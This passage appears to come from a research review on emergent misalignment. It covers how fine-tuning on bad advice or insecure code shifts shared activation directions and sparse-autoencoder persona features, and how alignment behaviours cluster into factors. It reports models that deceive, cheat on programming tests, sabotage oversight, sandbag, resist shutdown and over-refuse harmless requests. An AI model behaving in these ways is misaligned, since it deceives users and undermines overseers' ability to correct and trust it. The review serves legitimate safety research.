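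All of Nadaf's own experiments used one 14B model. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on insecure code caused less misalignment when the requests for the code were educational, but this model did not reproduce that effect. The ordinary insecure-code fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in a measurement of the first training step, which pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the request was not educational. The causal results are therefore good evidence about fine-tunes on bad advice, but much weaker evidence about those on insecure code.

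### Shared attention heads

Two fine-tunes could move activations in the same direction through different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same three kinds of bad advice. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

For each of the 368 heads in the layers before layer 23, they copied the head's output from a fine-tune into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards that fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. If each fine-tune's top five had been picked at random, the expected number in common would be 5 × (5/368)², or about 0.0009. All the top-five heads were in the six layers just before layer 23, but limiting the random choice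 to the 96 heads in those layers raises the expected number to only 0.014.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each fine-tune's top five heads with the original model's output while the fine-tune was answering:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

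The answers did not become less coherent. The heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although they account for less than half of it in the medical fine-tune. This test used the top five heads from each fine-tune, only three of which were common to all the fine-tunes, so a separate experiment swapped just those three between fine-tunes. The transplanted heads reproduced 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

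All three misalignment directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical fine-tune had written, so the directions were likely to be similar from the start. A head that strongly affects layer 23 might also rank highly after any kind of fine-tuning. Replacing the heads in a fine-tune on good medical advice hardly changed its preferences, but Haseeb and Tahir did not rank that model's heads. The behavioural tests used only nine prompts.

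### When the training data has a different format

The three advice datasets cover different subjects, but in each, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the shared direction depends on this format. They rewrote advice as code while keeping its content, for example by turning a false claim about who can donate blood into a function that returned the wrong eligibility. Training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as training on the conversational versions.

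They also compared misalignment directions from fine-tunes with different formats:

| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
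| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The high cosine between bad medical advice and unpopular tastes is surprising, because a taste for something like out-of-tune recorder solos is harmless. Both datasets can cause broad misalignment, so the similarity could come from a shared harmful character. It could also come from a shared conversational format. The cosine dropped to 0.46 when only the format of the medical advice changed, which suggests that format has a substantial effect.

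In Olmo, removing the medical fine-tune's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code fine-tune's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A defence built from one misaligned model could therefore make another more misaligned. Li and colleagues did not report removing a random direction in this test, so the increase may partly reflect the general disruption caused by removing any direction.

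Format also helps to predict which questions will trigger misalignment. Before any harmful training, Li and colleagues measured how far the original model's activation for each of 822 questions lay from the average activation for the training data. After training, the nearer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. (They averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 questions, which removes noise and makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single questions.)

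They take this as evidence against a general evil persona, since telling the original model to be evil did not produce the same pattern. The average correlation under the evil prompt was only −0.08, but the four models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so strong correlations in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. A persona could also depend on context. If training teaches a model to become reckless when someone asks for advice, similar questions will activate the persona more strongly. The result rules out a persona that affects every answer equally, but the models could still share a persona direction.

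*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found more similarity across datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of data and computed the difference between each model's average activations for harmful and harmless answers. The differences for the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. Those for the fine-tunes on bad legal and security advice had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical one.

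Yet these models described themselves differently. When asked to choose which of two descriptions fitted them, the medical, financial and sports models chose that of a misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials, while the legal, security and insecure-code models always chose that of an aligned AI. The legal and security models still gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions when given ten attempts at each. The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B.

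In every fine-tune, the direction for harmful answers was almost perpendicular to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues infer that the model encodes the two independently. A shared direction for harmful answers therefore does not imply a shared character, if character includes how a model describes itself. However, the two directions came from different tasks, and answers to a rating question may differ from open-ended advice in ways that hide a common component.

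### Different behaviour at the same overall rate

Behavioural tests can show whether fine-tunes differ in ways that a shared direction does not capture. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They excluded questions on the same subject as the training data and trained harmless versions for comparison.

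The overall misalignment rate on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues explained 59.5% of the variation in these behavioural profiles. A general dimension therefore accounts for more than half of the differences between fine-tunes, but it explains some behaviours much better than others. The misalignment rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans, 43% in sycophancy and only 28% in deception.

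Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Most of these pairs probably had a rate of zero, since so many tied exactly. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an overall rate of zero, averaged over the eight models, but still increased discrimination. Some of the difference may therefore arise because eight questions are too few to detect mild misalignment. The profiles became more alike at the highest overall rates, possibly because several behaviours were already near the top of their scales.

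Domingues and colleagues also found that models varied widely in susceptibility. The average change across behaviours was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, which barely responded to any dataset. They suggest that their training method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Researchers cannot use such a model to test whether harmful fine-tunes share a direction until a training method changes its behaviour.

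### Fine-tunes on the Dark Triad

Psychologists' dark traits offer a more controlled test, because a researcher can train one and measure the others. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained seven models to answer published questionnaires as an extremely narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian person would. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items. They then gave the models a different questionnaire that scores all three traits from 1 to 5. The table shows how far each score rose above the average for the original models:

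| Trained trait | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |

Psychopathy rose most whichever trait was targeted, partly because it started lowest. On average, the untargeted traits rose 88% as much as the targeted one. This looks like movement along one general dimension, close to the dark factor that Moshagen and colleagues proposed for people.

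Smaller differences suggest some separate structure. Training on narcissism raised narcissism more than training on either of the other traits. It also raised cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel, from 3.62 to 4.16, while Machiavellian training left it unchanged. Among the 318 people whom Lulla and colleagues tested, cognitive empathy also predicted narcissism but not the other two traits. In moral dilemmas where causing harm was wrong whether judged by rules or by consequences, Machiavellian models chose harm 54% of the time and narcissistic models 40%, compared with 22% for the original models.

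These models were trained on questionnaires and tested mostly on questionnaires, so part of the general dimension may be a tendency to give disagreeable answers. Lulla and colleagues reduced one source of bias by balancing "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" in the training data. They did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether the three kinds of training shift them in the same direction.

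### A shift or a collapse?

The studies so far mostly treat misalignment as a move from one character towards another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart.

The two changes have different geometry. Let h(p) be the activation when a model plays persona p, and suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector d for every persona:

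h′(p) = h(p) + d

The differences between personas stay the same, and so do their principal components. If d points towards recklessness, every persona becomes more reckless, but recklessness relates to the other traits as before. A collapse would change the differences themselves:

h′(p) = m + A(h(p) − m)

Here m is the average persona, and the matrix A shrinks some directions more than others. If Σ is the covariance of the persona activations before fine-tuning, the covariance afterwards is AΣAᵀ. Traits that used to vary separately may now vary together, so a trait structure measured before fine-tuning no longer applies. A third possibility, under persona selection, is that the default Assistant moves towards a darker character while the other characters stay where they were.

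The researchers looked for collapse by having models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing 100 personas, ten times each. They compared the original versions of four models with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 73% after insecure-code training, and 48% after secure-code training.

Differences between the personas' average ratings also grew by 70% on average across the models. This is compatible with collapse, because cruder answers can push the averages further apart. If four personas give ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard deviation is about 1.1. If the ratings become 0, 0, 5 and 5, it rises to 2.5, although only two kinds of persona can still be told apart.

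A measure of consistency across repeated answers by the same persona also fell, by 75% after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. Training on bad medical, financial and sports advice increased the differences between personas by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, so collapse is a more plausible explanation for insecure code than for bad advice.

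The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The insecure-code fine-tunes showed no clear loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still made no errors when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format. But neither check rules out a preference for extreme ratings, which could produce polarised answers without damaging the personas.

Activations provide more direct evidence. Across 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the participation ratio at the final layer by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Shifting every persona equally would not change this ratio, so some differences between personas must have changed. But the effect was small in most layers, and the final layer is where the model prepares its next word, so the drop may reflect less variety in wording more than in character.

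The paper also argues that the insecure-code models had not simply adopted a toxic persona. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, whereas the insecure-code models without a role still rated both highly. But Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model described itself as aligned while giving harmful answers, so the high ratings could instead come from an intact self-description. Questionnaires alone cannot distinguish this from a collapse.

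### From one checkpoint to other model families

The evidence for a shared direction is strongest when models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on bad advice. Independent groups have found such a direction in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and removing it reduces misalignment. The evidence is mixed for models fine-tuned on insecure code, even when they start from the same checkpoint.

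*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* extracted a persona direction from a base model and added it to another checkpoint with the same pretraining. This produced broad misalignment, although the base model could not express the persona coherently. The paper describes the persona as a structured subspace rather than a single axis.

Researchers have not shown that different model families share a direction for misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four families, using a linear map fitted from one model's activations to another's to transfer misalignment directions. The transferred directions reduced how often unwanted code appeared in answers by 13 to 46 percentage points. However, random and perpendicular directions of the same strength worked about as well, so the reduction doesn't show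 that the models share a direction.

The translation may have been too crude, so this negative result does not prove that the families organise misalignment differently. Researchers could avoid translation by making the same set of fine-tunes in each family and comparing the tables of cosines between them. Li and colleagues' results allow a limited version of this comparison. In both Olmo and Qwen, the conversational datasets yielded similar directions, while at least one code dataset had a slightly negative cosine with medical advice. The six datasets that Weckauff and colleagues used would give 15 cosines per family, enough for a first test of whether the pattern recurs.

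## Sparse features: one misaligned persona or several

If fine-tuning makes a model cruel, sarcastic and reckless, a difference of averages combines all three changes in one vector. This may be one reason models fine-tuned on bad advice seem to share a direction. Sparse autoencoders can break such a vector into smaller parts and show whether the same parts change in every misaligned model.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

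A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the two steps with equations equivalent to these:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

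ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ removes negative values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features. Training determines the features, and researchers then label them by reading the texts that activate each one most, usually with help from a language model.

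Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token, on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. The autoencoder can therefore show changes only in features the base model already had, so the finding that misalignment draws on personas from pretraining is partly a result of the method.

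To find the features that fine-tuning changed, they ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature:

Δᵢ = mean zᵢ after fine-tuning − mean zᵢ before

They numbered the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from misaligned models also reduced misalignment.

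### The toxic persona

Feature #10, the toxic persona, had the strongest effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples of texts that activate it. In one, wartime German airmen laugh about shooting at a crowd. In another, a fan-fiction character plans to trap Harry Potter into marriage. In a third, a man boasts about his system for seducing women.

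Wang and colleagues argue that the feature represents a character instead of a single trait. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks and offensive passages. It is more active on jailbreaks that give the model a rule-breaking character to play than on those that use another trick, such as claiming to need harmful advice for historical research. A randomly chosen jailbreak of the first kind produces a higher peak activation than one of the second kind about 93% of the time. When they steered GPT-4o with the feature, its answers sounded like those of a comically evil character.

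This is good evidence that the feature depends on who is speaking as well as on the topic. The airmen, the schemer and the seducer are very different characters, but they share a disregard for other people, which is close to the dark factor proposed for humans. The feature could therefore equally be a trait that many villains have. Texts in which an otherwise kind character does something callous would help show whether the feature represents a persona or a trait.

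Four of the other nine features involve sarcasm: sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, and ironic lists of what not to do. The rest include understatement, scathing reviews and conflict in fiction. The ten features have more similar directions than random features do, and the four sarcasm features are the most similar, but no two directions are identical. Some of the features may be closer to writing styles than to traits. For example, a model trained on terrible advice could be imitating satire, which also contains terrible advice.

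### Different data, different profiles

The toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the synthetic datasets, and its average activation on a single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart. The test was somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using many of the same misaligned models. More impressively, the feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

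The separation did not hold for every kind of data. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned responses even though the feature's activation hardly rose. Those models were also often incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think their misalignment is a different phenomenon.

The misaligned models also differed from one another. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Behaviour differed in a similar way, with models trained on obviously wrong advice giving more absurd answers and recommending illegal actions more often. Models trained on insecure code differed most, showing less misalignment overall but talking more about control and privacy violations.

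The features also had different effects when used for steering. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without making answers less accurate, while the satire feature reduced accuracy.

Deception seems to be partly separate too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but it became more deceptive, and its toxic persona feature became more active. A new search found a deception feature, which was the second most effective at making the model confidently answer questions that required tools it did not have. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase this behaviour, although it did make the model sabotage oversight and invent facts more often. A monitor for the toxic persona feature would have detected the cheating model, but the feature does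 not control every kind of dishonesty.

### One common factor or several traits

Features that rise together could all depend on one factor, or the same bad data could raise several separate traits. Comparing misaligned models with aligned ones can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that every feature will be higher in the misaligned group. Differences among the misaligned models are more informative. If one factor explained all the changes, the increase in feature i after training on dataset d would be:

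Δᵢ(d) = λᵢ s(d)

Here s(d) is how far the dataset moves the factor and λᵢ is the feature's loading. The increases in any two features would then have the same ratio for every dataset. Suppose a dataset of obvious errors raises sarcasm by 4 units and understatement by 1, while a dataset of subtle errors raises them by 1 and 3. No pair of loadings fits both results, because the ratios differ.

Features need not rise in fixed proportions, because a feature stays at zero until its input is large enough. But if all the loadings are positive, a dataset that moves the factor further should raise every feature at least as much as one that moves it less. In GPT-4o, datasets with obvious errors activate sarcasm features more, while those with subtle errors activate understatement features more, which is hard to explain with one factor. The autoencoder's limit of 64 active features could contribute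 to this pattern, since a rising feature can push another out. A general factor with narrower features beneath it fits these results better than either a single factor or entirely separate traits.

A different way of ranking features gives more support to the general factor. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

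δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

In this formula, a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how small changes in the activation would make the answer less likely. The estimate is high if the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from a model trained on bad health advice, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

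The same feature came first in both comparisons. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Its direction is close to words such as "outrage" and "unleash", hence its label, the provocative feature. Hostility to humans and flattery of users seem to have little in common, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared cause. That cause may be an exaggerated way of speaking, though, because exaggerated answers can threaten people or agree with them too enthusiastically.

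### Features that fine-tuning suppresses

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features in GPT-4o that weakened most. Many of the features that are most effective at restoring good behaviour involve giving advice or answering questions. The feature that weakened most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model.

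Subtracting this assistant feature did not have much the same effect as adding the toxic persona, as it should if the two were opposite ends of one dimension. It made answers whimsical and abstract, much as steering away from the Assistant Axis made two models mystical and poetic. Many of the features that restored good behaviour also did little to misalign the original model. Leaving the Assistant character and becoming malicious may therefore be separate changes that training on bad advice produces together.

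OpenAI's selection method exaggerates the contrast between the features. The toxic persona and similar features were the best of 1,000 at causing misalignment, while the assistant features were the best of another 1,000 at removing it. Each group would look strongest on the test used to choose it, even if the two groups were more alike than the comparison suggests.

### The same search in four open models

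Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in models from three families. They compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. This removes changes caused by the subject alone. They looked at the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each comparison.

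Most of these features had no obvious connection to alignment, and many tracked particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. Among the others, the same categories recurred in all four models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, crisis support, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 promising features per model and steered versions trained on good advice with them:

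| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | about 35% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62% figure comes from one feature in Gemma 3, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", and no other feature had a rate near that. In the other three models, random features from the same lists of 200 gave average rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones, so the effects were not a general result of steering.

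Steering Gemma 2 with any one of three features produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time. One feature led to declarations of godlike power, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to calls for collective action. These differences don't show up in an overall misalignment rate.

The rankings also show which changes depend on the subject of the bad advice. These are the positions of four Gemma 3 features among those that rose most:

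| Feature | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic asides | 24 | 30 | 32 |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 120 | 87 | 92 |
| Taboo content | 6,834 | 31 | 56 |
| Lethal force | 4,063 | 200 | Fell |

The sarcasm and jailbreak features rose consistently, as expected if they shared a common factor, while the other two depended heavily on the training data. Vetter and colleagues prioritized features that appeared in several rankings, so the full set probably contains a larger share of features that depend on the subject. They also trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

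Subtracting features from misaligned models gave less consistent results. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona cut misalignment from 35% to 5% after medical training, but only from 25% to 16% after legal training. Adding a feature for dystopian science fiction caused misalignment in only 4% of answers, yet subtracting it reduced misalignment to between 4% and 9% in all three fine-tunes. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for luring and entrapping people barely changed the rate in any fine-tune. The amount of misalignment a feature causes when added is therefore a poor predictor of how much subtracting it will reduce misalignment in a model that is already misaligned.

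### Tracing features to web text

If the features come from pretraining, the texts that activate them may show what the model learned from it. The developers of these four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from an open collection as a substitute. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation.

The villain-like features were active mostly on pages about dark fictional characters, manipulation and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse. Many of these pages came from fan sites, blogs and political opinion pieces. The sarcasm features were active on pages that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. This difference supports separating character from style, since the villain-like features follow what a text is about and the sarcasm features follow how it is written.

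Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked pages raised the corresponding feature for 21 of the 23 features, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three features, Vetter and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B write a suitable question for each human-written page and GPT-4o-mini tidy the pages. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the pages, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Material chosen with a Gemma 3 feature also worked on Gemma 2.

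The content matters, and so does presenting it as something an assistant would say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating a new one, which fits the persona selection hypothesis. But their ranking shows only which pages activate a feature now. To show that such pages created the feature, researchers would have to add or remove them during pretraining.

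### What counts as one feature

The number of persona features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training favours using fewer active features and each object then needs only one instead of two.

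They found similar combinations in GPT-2. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Smaller autoencoders also miss some features that larger ones find. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder half its size.

The four sarcasm features in GPT-4o could therefore be one feature that a large autoencoder has split, much as psychologists divide a broad trait into facets. The toxic persona feature could combine cruelty, contempt and a theatrical voice. The number of features found doesn't establish how many dimensions misalignment has, whether it is ten in an autoencoder with 2.1 million features or one in a smaller autoencoder.

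The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2, where they trained 96 smaller autoencoders. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, a loose threshold at which one feature can account for only about half of the other's squared length. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to track spelling or punctuation and had little effect on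 the model's predictions, so a persona feature with a strong effect is more likely to be stable. But they did not test persona features, and GPT-2 is a very small model.

The unstable features still occupied much the same subspace from one run to the next, but different autoencoders learned different axes within it. Factor analysis has the same ambiguity with rotation. Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of persona features may therefore be better than comparing single features.

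Vetter and colleagues report that three of their four effective Llama features had appeared in an earlier analysis. Both analyses used the same autoencoders, so the overlap supports their method of selecting features but doesn't show that a newly trained autoencoder would find the same features.

### Matching features between models

Features with similar labels in different models may not measure the same thing. A language model wrote most of the labels Vetter and colleagues used, and they selected features partly by reading those labels. Plausible labels are also easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others that found convincing descriptions even for features from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights.

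Features with the same accurate label can have very different effects across models. All four models had features related to jailbreaks or role-play, but the strongest such feature caused misalignment in 62% of answers in Gemma 3, 16% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. Some of the gap may come from the models' size or the layers chosen for steering. A shared label does not establish measurement invariance, because it doesn't show how large the readings are or what else affects them.

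A stricter comparison would ignore the labels and compare the features' activations on the same texts. Vetter and colleagues have already run their million pages through all four models. Correlating two features' activations across those pages would show whether they rise on the same material, and comparing groups of features would account for the possibility that models may represent the same traits along different axes. Researchers would still need texts with independently rated levels of a trait to test whether the same activation indicates the same level of that trait in each model.

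## Factor analyses of how models behave

Researchers can also look for trait structure without examining a model's internals, by applying factor analysis or principal component analysis to many models' scores on behavioural tests. These studies have found between one and six dimensions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and behaviours they tested.

### A general alignment factor

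In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 released models from nine developers, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, privacy protection and power-seeking. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork lost money too, and later mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (exemplary).

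Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the rest. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept only the first, whose eigenvalue was 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34 from random data. Petrova and Burden call this component a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor of intelligence. They suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours could represent the others, and that training on one might improve the rest.

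With fewer models than behaviours, they could not run the standard checks on whether a sample is large enough for factor analysis. They argue that the result is nonetheless robust because several indicators agree, including the high average correlation and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. But these indicators are not independent. Alpha depends only on the number of behaviours k and their average correlation r, if every behaviour has the same variance:

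α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, this gives 0.98. An average correlation of only 0.20 would still give 0.90.

Parallel analysis is good evidence for the first component but weak evidence against a second. By a rough calculation, the second-largest component in random data of this size accounts for about 11% of the variance. Because the first component accounted for 60%, a second would have needed to explain more than a quarter of the remaining variance to pass, and a real but smaller dimension could easily have failed.

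The list of behaviours also favours a large first component because many of its items overlap. It includes deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and lying by omission, and both "privacy" and "privacy protection". Strategic deception and preference falsification have the highest loadings, both 0.96. At the other extreme, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) loads only 0.23. But the models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on sandbagging, and scores that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the low loading doesn't show that it is a separate trait.

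Petrova and Burden found that self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.11), and they suggest that it may conflict with general alignment. However, the strongest negative correlation involving self-preservation was −0.26, which is not statistically significant, because with 24 models a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in size to differ significantly from zero.

The loading's negative sign is also confusing. In their example, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a model that supports keeping the switch scores 5, so a high score means less self-preservation. Taken literally, the negative loading would mean that better-aligned models resist shutdown slightly more, but Petrova and Burden conclude that they resist it less. The data fit neither conclusion well, because self-preservation was unrelated to most of the other behaviours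 in this sample.

### Capability and company policy

More capable models might do better on every test because they understand the scenarios better. To check this, Petrova and Burden compared the general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks. For the 19 models they could compare, the correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.89.

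Capability scores normally show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks.

Other studies found a weaker link between capability and safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models working as agents for unsafe behaviour, safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular rating of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the absolute correlation between capability and misalignment fell from 0.45 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 21 to 40 models. Among models from the same organisation, correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero.

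Which company made a model seems to matter more. After adjusting for capability, *Safety, or Just Capability?* attributes to the company about 34% of the variation in misalignment ranks and 57% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models in Petrova and Burden's ranking, and Mistral made the bottom three. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the behaviours may correlate because developers train for many goals at once. If so, the general factor would mainly measure how much a company invests in alignment.

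Comparing models from a single developer removes some of these differences. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found a much weaker general factor. Scores on a large set of alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. Differences in company policy may not fully explain the drop, because OpenAI's tests came from many sources, while Petrova and Burden's scenarios shared a format and a judge.

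Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which is better evidence that alignment behaviours are connected. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as honesty about uncertainty and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing. The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

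In a stricter version, the new data covered only health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, including one that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. So training on one subject can improve many behaviours. But those behaviours may not share a single dimension, because data that reward several good traits could move several dimensions at once.

### Tests that reward opposite behaviour

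In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, so they had many models and few tests, the reverse of Petrova and Burden's situation. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, which allows for some questions being harder or more informative than others.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.97. The first factor, refusal strictness, contrasts three benchmarks of harmful requests with one of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the harmless ones, so a model can raise its score on most safety benchmarks by refusing indiscriminately. Petrova and Burden's list includes no behaviour that measures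 needless refusal. Adding several such behaviours might have split their general factor, much as the choice of trait words affects which factors psychologists find.

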